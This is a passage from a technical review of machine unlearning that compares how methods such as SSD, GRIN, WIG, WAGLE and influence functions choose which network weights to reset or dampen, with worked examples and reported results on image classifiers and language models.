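where the two values are its diagonal Fisher information on the forget set and on the whole training set. The threshold *α* was 10 in most of their experiments with a standard image classifier.

Deleting every selected weight would treat one that barely passes the threshold like one that only the forget set uses. SSD instead shrinks each selected weight by the factor

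$$\beta_i=\min\!\left(\lambda\,\frac{F_i^{\mathrm{all}}}{F_i^{\mathrm{forget}}},\;1\right)$$

where *λ* is usually 1. The more a weight specialises in the forget set, the closer it moves to zero. No further training follows, so the owner of the model can compute the Fisher information on the training data once and then discard the data. Using the whole training set instead of the retain set makes this possible, and the two give nearly the same values if the forget set is small.

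In the four-weight example, the memorised input is the forget set. Using curvature as the Fisher information gives the following ratios.

| Weight | Role | Forget set | All data | Ratio | Value after SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Common pattern | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| *b* | Memorised example | 25 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.02 |
| *d* | Rare general skill | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 2 |

Unlike the average score, the ratio separates *b* from *d* completely. It also protects *a* if *a*'s curvature is 30 on every input, because 30 divided by 30 is 1. Reducing *b* from 2 to 0.02 raises the loss on the memorised example by about 49, compared with 50 for deleting *b*. The unused weight *c* has no Fisher information on either set, so SSD doesn't select it.

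The example works because only one input uses *b*. If *b* also had a curvature of 25 on ten other inputs, its average would be 2.75 and its ratio about 9, so SSD would not change it. For weights that matter equally to every input that uses them, a threshold of 10 therefore selects only those used by fewer than a tenth of the inputs, and a passage stored in more widely shared weights would remain in the network.

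The size of the forget set also limits the ratio. Because the full training set includes the forget set, the ratio can't exceed the number of training examples divided by the number to forget. If the forget set is a tenth of the data, no ratio can exceed 10 and a threshold of 10 selects nothing. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues used forget sets of this size in their comparison. When the forget set was two classes, SSD left accuracy on it 11.2 points higher than the retrained model's. When it was random images, the difference was only 1.6 points, but accuracy on new images was 11.6 points lower than the retrained model's. The comparison also favours DEL because DEL can repair the network by training it on the retain set.

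SSD's best results are for removing whole classes. When Foster and colleagues used it to remove the rocket class from a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, SSD changed only 1.7% of the weights. Accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9% to zero, the same as for a retrained model, while accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.3% to 74.5%. This took about two minutes, compared with half an hour for retraining. But a network mostly learns a general pattern from hundreds of photographs of rockets, so we can learn little about memorised data from this result.

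Forgetting 100 random CIFAR-10 images is closer to the problem of memorisation, but this test could hardly distinguish SSD from doing nothing. The original network classified 95.3% of these images correctly, compared with 94.1% for a retrained network and 93.6% for the network after SSD. SSD also lowered accuracy on the remaining images by an average of 2.0 points, even though there was little to forget.

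### A score that doesn't need the loss

In a later version of SSD, Foster and colleagues replaced the Fisher information with

$$\Omega_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\,\lVert f(x_k)\rVert^2}{\partial w_i}\right|$$

where *f*(*x<sub>k</sub>*) is the list of the network's outputs for example *k*. The selection and dampening steps stay the same. They point out that a score without labels would help someone who wants to remove a catalogue of copyrighted images without knowing how the training data labelled them.

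A score based on the squared output could also suit memorised data better, because it doesn't vanish just because the network has fitted an example. In the earlier case of a weight of 2 with an input of 5 and a target of 10, the gradient of the loss was zero because the output was exactly right, but the gradient of the squared output is 2 × 10 × 5 = 100.

The loss-free version's results for whole classes were similar to those of SSD, with some differences in individual cases. With lamps as the forget set, a vision transformer still classified 36.9% of them correctly after SSD and none after the loss-free version. Both methods need a suitable threshold to work. The table shows how *α* affects the removal of rockets from CIFAR-100 with the loss-free version.

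| Threshold *α* | Accuracy on rockets | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 16.9% |
| 5 | 0% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 0% | 75.7% |
| 25 | 0% | 76.1% |
| 50 | 71.9% | 76.3% |

Foster and colleagues describe thresholds from 5 to 25 as a wide plateau, which is a fair description for this class. A threshold outside that range makes the network either useless or almost unchanged.

### Gradient ratios in language models

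Anjarlekar and Pombra (2026), in *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*, apply a similar comparison to language models. Their method, GRIN, scores each weight by

$$s_i=\frac{|G_i^{\mathrm{forget}}|}{|G_i^{\mathrm{retain}}|+\varepsilon}$$

where the two values of *G* are gradients of the loss on the forget set and on the retain set. The small number *ε* prevents division by zero. It equals the 5th percentile of the retain gradients, so 95% of the weights have a larger gradient than this on the retain set. GRIN selects the weights with the highest scores and adds a little random noise to them. An existing unlearning algorithm then updates only these weights. The noise is meant to help because a model that already fits its data has small gradients, which give an unlearning algorithm little to work with.

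GRIN doesn't square the gradients of individual examples, so gradients that cancel within the retain set can make an important weight look unimportant. Another problem arises if the forget and retain sets together make up the training data, because their total gradients then cancel exactly for each weight at a minimum of the loss. If the forget set is a tenth of the data, its average gradient is nine times as large as the retain set's for every weight. Only *ε* then keeps the scores from all being equal, and the resulting ranking depends only on the size of each weight's gradient on the forget set, as in SalUn. Real models stop short of an exact minimum, so the ratio can still be informative, but how informative it is depends on how training ended.

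Anjarlekar and Pombra tested the method on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors, using a 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 that had learned the answers. The forget set covered 10% of the authors, and the unlearning algorithm trained the model to decline to answer questions about them. In the table, overlap is the share of the correct answer's wording that the model reproduces, and confidence is a measure of the probability it assigns to the key facts. Both range from 0 to 1.

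| Weights updated | Overlap, forget set | Confidence, forget set | Overlap, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.980 | 0.971 | 0.982 |
| All | 0.084 | 0.921 | 0.908 |
| Random selection | 0.092 | 0.965 | 0.903 |
| Largest forget-set gradients | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.911 |
| Highest ratios, without noise | 0.079 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| Highest ratios, with noise (GRIN) | 0.076 | 0.948 | 0.956 |

The ratio was better than plain gradient size at preserving the answers about other authors, so comparing the two sets of data helped here. All the methods stopped the model from giving the answers it was meant to forget, but its confidence in the key facts hardly changed, falling from 0.971 to 0.948 with GRIN. The model had apparently learned to decline without losing much of the information. Updating all the weights lowered this confidence more than GRIN did.

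The other main test used WMDP-Cyber, a set of multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks. The original model answered 45% correctly, and random guessing would give 25%. GRIN lowered the score to 26%, while the model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.7%. Without noise, the ratio lowered the WMDP-Cyber score to 28.0%, which was no better than the 27.4% from plain gradient size. A random selection of weights left the score at 34%. These questions test knowledge of a subject, so the result doesn't show how well GRIN removes a memorised passage.

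GRIN's masks are also large. For TOFU, Anjarlekar and Pombra tried updating 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the weights and kept the best result. Even the smallest of these masks would cover more than a billion weights. The selected weights were more often in the MLPs than in the attention layers.

### How results vary between training runs

Two networks trained in the same way on the same data still differ if they have different training seeds, the numbers that determine a network's random starting weights and the order in which it sees the examples. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, note that researchers often test unlearning on only one trained network, though they may repeat the unlearning procedure on it several times.

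To see how much this matters, Lanyon and colleagues trained 75 image classifiers for each dataset and ran each unlearning method ten times on every one of them. If *I* is the number of trained networks and *J* the number of unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is

$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\mathrm{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

where the two values of *σ*² are the variance between trained networks and the variance between unlearning runs on the same network. Repeating the unlearning procedure reduces only the second.

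For SSD's published code, these variances were 120.0 and 40.4 for accuracy on the classes to be kept, averaged over ten forget classes. Ten unlearning runs on one network would therefore give an average with a standard deviation of 11.1 percentage points. One run on each of ten networks would reduce this to 4.0, although training ten networks takes far longer than training one.

Results behind the averages differ widely between classes, and a few difficult ones probably account for much of the variance. Foster and colleagues had already reported one such failure, in which removing the class "baby" from CIFAR-100 with SSD reduced a standard image classifier's accuracy on the other classes to 44.1%, compared with 73.1% for a retrained one. They reported a standard deviation of zero for this result because they treated SSD as deterministic and tested a single network.

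Lanyon and colleagues found that the published code was not fully deterministic. It averages the gradients within each batch before squaring them, the same error that van de Ven found in software for continual learning. The scores therefore depend on which examples share a batch. Gradients also tend to cancel more in a batch of mixed classes than in a batch of one class, so the error may inflate the ratio for a single-class forget set.

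Correcting the error made SSD repeatable on a given network, but results still varied between networks. Lanyon and colleagues report that their corrected code is more stable and closer to retraining. In their figures, the variance between networks fell from 120.0 to 93.0 for accuracy on the classes to be kept, but rose from 0.1 to 455 (a standard deviation of about 21 points) for accuracy on the class to be forgotten. They kept the old threshold of 10 and note that the corrected version needs tuning. If the error had inflated the ratios, the same threshold would now select fewer weights, and some networks would forget too little.

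The loss-free version was far more consistent after the correction, with a variance between networks of zero on the class to be forgotten and 0.06 on the others. It was less reliable when forgetting part of a class, such as the rockets within a broader class of vehicles, where accuracy on the images to be forgotten had a standard deviation of about 6.6 points. Lanyon and colleagues describe this version as dividing each ratio by the largest one in its layer. Foster and colleagues don't mention this step, so the two papers may not have tested exactly the same method.

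The results of training on random labels, which SalUn combines with its mask, varied little between networks when the task was to forget a whole class. This procedure includes training on the retain set, which can repair damage in any network. SSD makes only one edit, so its results depend more on whether its scores suit the network.

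## Resetting weights with small, shared or privacy-revealing gradients

Deletion by Example Localization resets the weights that seem most important to the forget set, then trains on the retain set. Some rival methods follow the same two steps but reset almost the opposite weights. The best known of them resets weights with small gradients, where "gradient" means the difference between two gradients. The stated reason for resetting these weights is unrelated to low importance, so the method supports the low-importance rule less than it appears to.

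### The second-placed entry in the NeurIPS competition

In autumn 2023 the machine learning conference NeurIPS held a competition on unlearning, which drew 1,121 teams. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the task and analyses the leading entries. Teams submitted code that had to make a classifier, which guesses a person's age group from a photograph, forget roughly 2% of its training photographs in a fraction of the time that retraining takes. They had no access to the classifier or its training data. The original classifier got 99% of its training photographs right, while one retrained without the photographs to be forgotten got only 85.6% of those right, so there was a good deal of memorisation to undo.

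The organisers scored each entry by running it 512 times and comparing the results with 512 retrained models. For each photograph in the forget set, they looked at the probability that each model gave to the correct label, and tried many simple threshold rules for telling the two groups of models apart. They converted the error rates of the best rule into

$$\hat\varepsilon=\max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FNR}},\;\log\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FNR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}\right\}$$

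where FPR and FNR are the rule's two error rates and *δ* is a small constant. A rule that is wrong 20% of the time in both directions gives a value of about 1.4. The points for a photograph halve with every increase of 0.5. The final score is the average number of points, multiplied by the unlearned models' accuracy relative to the retrained ones, once for the retain set and once for new photographs.

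A team from Kookmin University in South Korea came second. Its method has three steps.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the forget set and on an equally large random sample of the retain set, and subtract one from the other.
2. Give new starting values to the 30% of the convolutional weights for which this difference is closest to zero.
3. Train on the retain set, with a learning rate for the other convolutional weights of only a tenth of the rate for the reset ones.

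*Machine Unlearning*, the organisers' slides by Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues, gives the team's reason. The team assumed that if a weight has similar gradients on the forget and retain sets, training on the retain set will have trouble removing what the weight learned from the forget set. The slides don't describe these weights as unimportant, and they may not be, since the difference between a weight's two gradients is zero whether both are 5 or both are 0.

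In a fully trained network, though, the rule has another effect, because the gradients from the two sets cancel at a minimum of the loss, as they do for GRIN. If the forget set is a share *p* of the data, then

$$g_i^{\mathrm{retain}}-g_i^{\mathrm{forget}}=-\frac{g_i^{\mathrm{forget}}}{1-p}$$

and the smallest differences belong to the weights with the smallest gradients on the forget set. These are the weights that SalUn would choose last. Real networks stop short of the minimum, and a random sample of the retain set adds noise, so the actual mask will be some mixture of weights that both sets use alike and weights that have little effect on either.

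In the four-weight example, with each weight 0.01 away from its best value, the difference is 0.25 for *b*, which stores the memorised input, about 0.0025 for *d*, and zero for *a* and *c*. The method would therefore reset the common pattern *a* and the unused *c*. Training on the retain set would then restore *a* and leave *b* unchanged, so the memorised example would return intact. In a real network, weights interact, so if *b* receives its input from units that depend on *a*, resetting *a* can make the memory in *b* useless.

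### How much the choice of weights contributed

Other leading entries reset different weights. The fourth-placed team reset the 99% of weights with the smallest magnitude, an extreme form of the low-importance rule. According to Triantafillou and colleagues, this entry achieved the best forgetting of those they analysed but also lost the most accuracy. Keeping only 1% of the weights made it close to retraining from scratch. The sixth-placed team reset the first and last layers, and the eighth-placed team reset randomly chosen layers. The fifth-placed team did not select particular weights. Half of its entry consisted of transposing every convolutional filter (swapping its rows and columns) and then training on the retain set.

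Several leading entries also beat the published methods that the organisers tested, including SalUn, although the teams had developed their entries for this score. The organisers didn't run the Kookmin procedure with a random 30% of the weights, so its second place supports the procedure as a whole but doesn't show that the mask helped.

A later benchmark makes the mask look even less important. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 methods on nine combinations of dataset and network, with ten trained networks for each and a forget set of a random 10% of the images. The Kookmin method, which the paper calls Masked Small Gradients, was among the most reliable and held up against a strong membership inference attack that judges each example separately. The method that transposes filters did similarly well on both counts. The competition winner, which resets no weights,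 was less reliable on the new datasets and networks. Damaging the convolutional layers and then repairing them on the retain set seems to work well even without first locating the memorised data.

Cadet and colleagues ran 300 trials to find good settings for each method, and judged the trials partly by how closely the resulting model matched a retrained one. Someone handling a real deletion request would not have a retrained model to compare with.

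### Resetting the weights that both sets share

Lee, Shin and colleagues, in *Weight initialization based on gradient similarity for versatile machine unlearning*, who also work at Kookmin University, developed the idea of similar gradients further in 2026. Their method, WIG, compares the whole spread of a weight's gradients instead of a single total. It computes the gradients on many small batches of the forget set and of the training set, and summarises each group by its mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, as if it followed a normal distribution. The similarity is the area that the two bell curves have in common:

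$$\mathrm{OVL}=\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{A-\mu_1}{\sigma_1}\right)+\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{B-\mu_2}{\sigma_2}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{A-\mu_2}{\sigma_2}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{B-\mu_1}{\sigma_1}\right)+1$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *A* and *B* are the two points where the curves cross. *A* is the lower point if the first curve is narrower. The value runs from 0 for curves that don't overlap to 1 for identical ones. It is about 0.68 for two curves with the same mean when one is twice as wide as the other.

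In each layer, WIG resets the weights with the highest overlap, often 30% or 40% of the layer's weights, to random values and then trains the network on the retain set. Comparing the forget set with the whole training set instead of the retain set avoids computing new retain-set statistics for every deletion request. This should barely affect the ranking, because if the forget set is a share *α* of the data, the overlap of the true distributions changes from *x* to *α* + (1 − *α*)*x* for every weight.

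The overlap doesn't depend on the scale of the gradients, so a weight with tiny gradients on both sets can score as high as one with large gradients. WIG therefore doesn't select for high or low importance. Rescaling units also doesn't change the ranking, although it distorts plain gradient size.

Lee and colleagues take their reasoning from continual learning, where a network's loss of old tasks is called catastrophic forgetting. Some remedies keep the gradients of the old and new tasks from conflicting. Unlearning needs the reverse, because training on the retain set should make the network forget the forget set. But weights that respond similarly to both sets encode shared features, so training on one set helps preserve the other. WIG resets these weights so that they don't hinder forgetting. Lee and colleagues call them the important weights, although WIG grew from the same idea as a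 method that other researchers named after small gradients.

One difficulty with this reasoning is that a retrained model would also learn most of the shared features. It would lack whatever can be learned only from the forget set, which in the four-weight example is stored in *b*, the weight with the least overlap. WIG, if it works, probably disturbs the features that memorised details depend on.

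### Results against several attacks

Lee and colleagues argue that many unlearning methods are fitted to one kind of attack. Training on random labels, for example, hides the forget set from an attacker who looks at the loss but leaves traces in the entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the labels. So they used several membership inference attacks. The table gives the distance from a retrained model, in percentage points, after forgetting a random 10% of CIFAR-10.

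| Method | Loss attack | Entropy attack | Confidence attack | Forget-set accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the retain set only | 16.7 | 29.9 | 35.3 | 17.7 | 24.9 |
| SSD | 12.0 | 24.6 | 29.7 | 13.5 | 20.0 |
| SalUn | 0.3 | 7.4 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| WIG | 2.8 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 3.2 |

WIG's average is only slightly better than SalUn's, but its results are more even across the attacks. After WIG, the network was still 4.2 points more accurate on the forget set than on new images, compared with 0.5 points for the retrained network.

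The stronger attack, which judges each example separately, showed a clearer difference between WIG and SalUn. It was right 59.6% of the time against WIG and 81.6% against SalUn (guessing would give 50%). In that test, WIG was less accurate on new images, at 81.5% compared with 86.7% for SalUn. On the competition's scoring, WIG reached 0.087, compared with 0.063 for SalUn and 0.061 for training on the retain set alone.

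In the most informative test for memorisation, Lee and colleagues swapped labels between two classes of training images, then used each method to unlearn those images. A network retrained without them confused the two classes on about 52 images in the forget set. Further training on the retain set alone left 3,471 such errors, SSD left 3,357 and SalUn left 335. WIG left 83, with slightly higher accuracy on new images than the retrained network.

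WIG also came slightly closer to the retrained model than SalUn did on two larger datasets. With a vision transformer on TinyImageNet, its average distance was 7.8 points, compared with 8.9 for SalUn. With a convolutional network on ImageNet, the distances were 5.1 and 5.4. But WIG did worse against the entropy attack on ImageNet, at 16.8 points to SalUn's 11.4. The ImageNet figures come from a single run. Lee and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its distance from the retrained model, so the figures reflect ideal tuning.

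### Similarity compared with importance

Lee and colleagues tested the choice of weights by changing only WIG's mask when forgetting one class of CIFAR-10. They tried the weights with the highest Fisher information on the forget set, those whose Fisher information on the forget set most exceeded that on the retain set (similar to SSD's rule), the largest weights, random weights, and weights with low or medium overlap.

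Every mask did better than no reset. With most masks, however, the distance from the retrained model grew as training on the retain set continued. It stayed small and stable only with the mask that selected the highest-overlap weights. Lee and colleagues interpret the growing distance as a return of the forgotten information. If they are right, the other masks left that information somewhere in the network, even those that selected the weights most important to the forget set.

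This is the best evidence for choosing shared weights, but it is limited to forgetting a whole class. When the forget set was random images, or 100 images from one class, the distance grew for WIG as well. With random images, the best result from a random mask was competitive with WIG's, though random masks were less consistent across settings. In a smaller test with five classes, WIG's overlap measure did better than a random mask but worse than a more exact measure of similarity that makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions. This ordering suggests similarity carries some useful information.

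### Weights that reveal who was in the training data

Fang and Kim (2026), in *Learnability and Privacy Vulnerability Are Entangled in a Few Critical Weights*, study which weights make a classifier vulnerable to membership inference. They aim to protect all the training data, so they have no forget set. Their findings suggest that the weights that reveal membership are not unimportant ones.

They first pruned the weights with the lowest weighted gradients from a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, then trained it further. Accuracy held up even with 90% of the weights removed, but the gap between the loss on training images and on new images did not narrow. The further training used the same images and could have restored part of the gap, so the deleted weights may have contributed to it.

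To score a weight's privacy vulnerability, Fang and Kim take a copy of the trained network and train it for 30 steps on the loss

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\mathrm{train}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{unseen}}$$

The first term keeps the network accurate on its training images. The second measures how far its outputs on unseen images are from those of the same network before training, so lowering it makes the network behave as if it had learned nothing about the unseen images. The two terms exaggerate the difference between training and unseen images that membership inference exploits. The parameter *λ*, which balances them, is 0.7 or 0.9. A weight's score is the sum of |*w*·*g*| over the 30 steps, where *w* is the weight's value and *g* is its gradient.

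Most weights scored low on both vulnerability and importance to accuracy. Fang and Kim say a very small fraction of the weights is vulnerable but don't give an exact figure. They rewound between 0.1% and 10% of the weights. Across all weights, the correlation between vulnerability and importance to accuracy was 0.83 in a convolutional network and 0.77 in a vision transformer. It was 0.94 within the convolutional layers and 0.91 within the transformer's attention and MLP layers.

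Part of this correlation is built into the scores. Both multiply the gradient by the same weight, and both include the loss on training images. The second term of the vulnerability loss also adds to the correlation. Making a network respond to new images as if it were untrained means destroying its general ability, and the gradients for that should be largest in the weights that ability depends on. A high correlation would therefore be likely even if individual memorised examples were stored in other weights.

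### Rewinding instead of deleting

Fang and Kim then reset the most vulnerable weights to their values from before training, froze them, and trained the rest with an existing privacy-preserving method. Resetting usually reduced accuracy to chance at first, but the subsequent training restored it. When the same weights were deleted instead, the network collapsed and did not recover. They conclude that these weights matter because of their position in the network, not their learned values.

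The table shows how rewinding affected two strong membership inference attacks, LiRA and RMIA, on CIFAR-10. RelaxLoss, HAMP and CCL are privacy-preserving training methods.

| Network and training method | Accuracy, without → with rewinding | AUC, LiRA | AUC, RMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, RelaxLoss | 77.1% → 76.9% | 0.71 → 0.68 | 0.67 → 0.68 |
| Convolutional, HAMP | 77.8% → 81.4% | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.80 → 0.80 |
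| Convolutional, CCL | 79.6% → 77.8% | 0.84 → 0.65 | 0.76 → 0.74 |
| Transformer, RelaxLoss | 57.2% → 56.8% | 0.73 → 0.56 | 0.73 → 0.63 |

Rewinding helped against LiRA in all four cases, sometimes greatly, but much less consistently against RMIA. On another dataset, adding it to CCL made RMIA more successful. Fang and Kim report no test of rewinding the same number of randomly chosen weights, so some of the benefit may come from rewinding any part of the network and retraining it with a privacy-preserving method.

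Their results still fit poorly with the low-importance rule. Pruning unimportant weights did not remove the privacy gap, while rewinding a few important ones often reduced it. But membership inference detects small differences in confidence across the training set, and the curvature edit described earlier suppressed word-for-word recitation. These two kinds of memorisation may depend on different weights.

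### From a reset to a storage place

A successful reset does not by itself show that the reset weights held the memorised data, because the training afterwards changes other weights too. The exception is DEL, which trains little besides the weights it has reset.

| Method | Weights reset | Weights trained afterwards | Data for that training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEL | Channels most important to the forget set | Reset channels and final layer | Retain set |
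| Kookmin entry | Smallest difference between gradients | All, with most of the change in reset weights | Retain set |
| WIG | Most similar gradients | All | Retain set |
| Rewinding | Most vulnerable to membership inference | All except the rewound ones | Full training set |

A memorised example can disappear because the weights that stored it were reset, because the weights used to retrieve it were reset, or because later training overwrote it in other weights. Testing the network before that training could in principle distinguish these explanations, but a network that has just had 30% of its weights reset may do little better than guess, in which case its failure to recall one example doesn't show which explanation is right.

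The reverse result is easier to interpret. If a memorised answer returns when a network trains only on the retain set after a reset, the information must have survived outside the reset weights, provided the network couldn't work out the answer from the retain set. Swapped labels meet this condition, so they give the most informative result for WIG. Training on the retain set without a reset left most of them in place, so the reset clearly contributed to their removal. Repeating that test with a random mask would show whether it mattered that the reset weights were the shared ones, but Lee and colleagues compared their masks on a forgotten class and on random images instead.

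## Influence functions as a way to choose weights

Unlearning is meant to reproduce the difference between the trained model and one retrained without the forget set, but none of the scores so far estimates that difference directly. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how much each weight would have differed if a training example had been left out. A mask can then select the weights with the largest estimated differences. The estimate depends on the curvature of the loss as well as its gradients, and its assumptions are least reliable for strongly memorised examples.

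### The leave-one-out estimate

Suppose training on *n* examples has reached a minimum of the average loss, so the examples' gradients cancel. Leaving out example *z* removes its share, (1/*n*)∇ℓ(*z*), where ∇ℓ(*z*) lists the gradients of its loss for all the weights. The remaining examples then have a combined gradient of −(1/*n*)∇ℓ(*z*), and the weights have to move until it is zero again. Moving them by *δ* changes the gradient by about *Hδ*, where *H*, the Hessian, is the full table of curvatures for every pair of weights. The required shift is therefore

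$$\delta\approx\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) derives the same formula by gradually changing the example's weight in the average. Removing the example completely means changing that weight by −1/*n* (*Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation*, 2025). For a forget set, the formula uses the sum of its examples' gradients.

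The shift also predicts how the model's outputs would change. For example, multiplying it by the gradient of the loss on a test image estimates how much that loss would rise or fall if *z* were left out. Most researchers use influence functions this way, to find the training examples that influenced an output.

### Self-influence and the memorisation score

If the test image is *z* itself, the result is the example's self-influence:

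$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell(z)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

This estimates how much the loss on *z* would rise if the model had never trained on it. Feldman's memorisation score is almost the same, but it measures the change in the probability of the right label and averages over many training runs. In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) replaced the loss with this probability and computed the score from a single trained model. They found that the ranking of examples was similar across models trained with different random seeds.

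The highest-scoring examples were unusual in the way Feldman's theory predicts. In the top-scoring tenth of negative film reviews, 36% of the phrases were positive, compared with 23% in negative reviews overall. Removing the top-scoring examples from training also lowered test accuracy more than removing random ones in all three language tasks tested.

The size of the scores is less convincing than their order. The highest score among the film reviews was 14.83. Zheng and Jiang's formula leaves out the factor 1/*n*, so this score has to be divided by 6,920, the number of training reviews. The estimated fall in probability is then about 0.002, which is very little for the most memorised example in the collection.

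### A preference for flat weights

If we keep only the diagonal of the Hessian, each weight's shift is its gradient *g* on the example divided by *nh*, where *n* is the number of training examples and *h* is the weight's average curvature. With 100 training examples and a gradient of 0.5, a weight with a curvature of 1 moves by 0.005, and one with a curvature of 0.25 moves by 0.02. The weight with lower curvature moves further because changing it raises the loss on the other examples less.

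This partly supports the low-importance rule. Among weights with a nonzero gradient on an example, the estimated shift tends to be larger where average curvature is low. But a weight with zero gradient on the example has no estimated shift, however low its curvature, so the choice of weights still depends on the forget set.

The four-weight example shows the difference from SalUn, which ranks weights by gradient size. Suppose again that training stops with each weight 0.01 away from its best value, and that weight *a* has a curvature of 30 on every input.

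| Weight | Role | Gradient on memorised example | Average curvature | Estimated shift | Part of self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Common pattern | 0.30 | 30 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |
| *b* | Memorised example | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| *d* | Rare general skill | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

SalUn would select *a* first, but influence functions select *b*. The unused weight *c* has zero gradient and zero curvature, so its shift is zero divided by zero. In practice, researchers add a small constant, called damping, to the curvature, which makes the shift zero.

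The last column is *g*²/(*nh*), each weight's contribution to self-influence. If the diagonal Fisher information replaces the curvature, this contribution equals the ratio that selective synaptic dampening (SSD) uses, divided by *n*. SSD can therefore be seen as an influence method that needs little computation, although Foster and colleagues did not derive it that way. Rescaling a unit makes the shift grow or shrink with the weight but does not change the contribution.

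### Where the estimate breaks down

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the Hessian has an inverse and that removing the example changes the model only slightly. Training of large networks usually stops before a minimum, and the loss has almost no curvature along some combinations of weights, which makes the inverse very large or undefined. *IMU* (2025) acknowledges that the Hessian may not be invertible in deep networks, and *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) calls assumptions such as convexity (a loss with a single valley) impractical.

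Under such assumptions, Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025) prove in *When unlearning is free* that if the forget set is a share *p* of the data, its effect on the test loss is generally proportional to *p*, and the error of the estimate is at most a constant times *p*². The error should therefore be negligible when *p* is small enough. However, the constant can be very large if removing the forget set leaves some weights with almost no curvature.

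The estimated shift is likely to be inaccurate for a weight that serves one memorised example. Suppose training includes weight decay, which adds 0.00125*w*² to the loss for each weight *w*. Weight *b* then settles at 1.98 instead of 2. Its gradient on the memorised input is −0.495 and its average curvature is 0.2525, so the estimated shift is −0.495/(100 × 0.2525), or about −0.02. But without the memorised input, only weight decay acts on *b* and pulls it to zero, a shift of −1.98. The estimate is about a hundred times too small because the memorised input supplied nearly all the curvature, and the formula holds the curvature fixed when the input is removed. The ranking still puts *b* first, so an influence-based mask can be useful even when the estimated shifts are badly wrong.

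Experimental tests of influence functions have given mixed results. Hong and colleagues review earlier studies in which influence estimates disagreed with actual retraining, and others that trace much of the disagreement to chance differences between training runs. For groups of examples, the estimates often ranked the effects well but could be far off in size. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning and, more fundamentally, that a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behaviour. The last point matters for masks, since a flat weight may have a large estimated shift precisely because moving it makes little difference.

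### WAGLE

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, used related mathematics to choose weights for unlearning in language models. They start from two nested problems. The outer one asks how much the loss on the forget set changes when a weight is scaled up or down a little. The inner one requires the model's weights to adjust so that the loss on the retain set stays as low as possible. After several approximations, each weight's score is

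$$S_i=w_i\,g_i^{\mathrm{forget}}-\frac{1}{\gamma}\,g_i^{\mathrm{retain}}\,g_i^{\mathrm{forget}}$$

where *γ* is a single number that replaces the whole Hessian of the retain loss. WAGLE selects the weights with the largest absolute scores. An existing unlearning algorithm then updates them, using the forget and retain sets together, and leaves the others fixed.

WAGLE's derivation is weaker than it looks, so the case for the method rests on its results. If a weight of 2 is multiplied by 1.1 and the model can then adjust freely, the weight can fall to about 1.82, which brings the product back to 2. The model is unchanged, so the exact answer to the nested problem is zero for every weight. WAGLE's score is nonzero because the approximation omits the term that describes this adjustment. Replacing the Hessian with one number also assumes the same curvature for every weight, which removes the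 preference for flat weights.

If the retain gradient is zero, the second term disappears and the score is the weighted gradient on the forget set, which Deletion by Example Localization also uses. The retain gradient should be zero at a minimum of the retain loss, which the derivation assumes. How close to zero it must be for the second term to be negligible depends on *γ*, which Jia and colleagues set to 0.000001 for TOFU, the benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. For a weight of 0.02, the second term is larger than the first unless the retain gradient is below 0.00000002. In practice, the score is probably close to the product of the two gradients, which favours weights that matter to both sets.

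On TOFU, the forget and retain sets together make up the fine-tuning data. At a minimum of the fine-tuning loss, their gradients are therefore proportional, as they were for GRIN. If the forget loss is the training loss with its sign reversed, the product ranks the weights by the size of their forget gradient, as SalUn does. The paper doesn't include a mask based on gradient size alone, which would show whether the two methods differ in practice.

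*γ* was equally small for a test of hazardous knowledge, but it was 10,000 for removing the Harry Potter books and 1,000,000 for making a model less toxic, both large enough to make the second term negligible. Jia and colleagues justify the difference by how closely the retain set resembles the training data, but they also found that the best value differed between tasks. So choosing *γ* is more like choosing between two scores than measuring curvature.

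### WAGLE compared with other masks

The table shows their results on TOFU with a 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2. The first number in each cell is the average of four measures of forgetting, and the second is the average of six measures of retained ability. Higher is better for both.

| Weights updated | Gradient difference | Negative preference optimisation | Training to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
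| None | 0.24 / 0.90 | 0.24 / 0.90 | 0.24 / 0.90 |
| All | 0.52 / 0.81 | 0.96 / 0.56 | 0.72 / 0.89 |
| Random | 0.50 / 0.81 | 0.95 / 0.42 | 0.72 / 0.88 |
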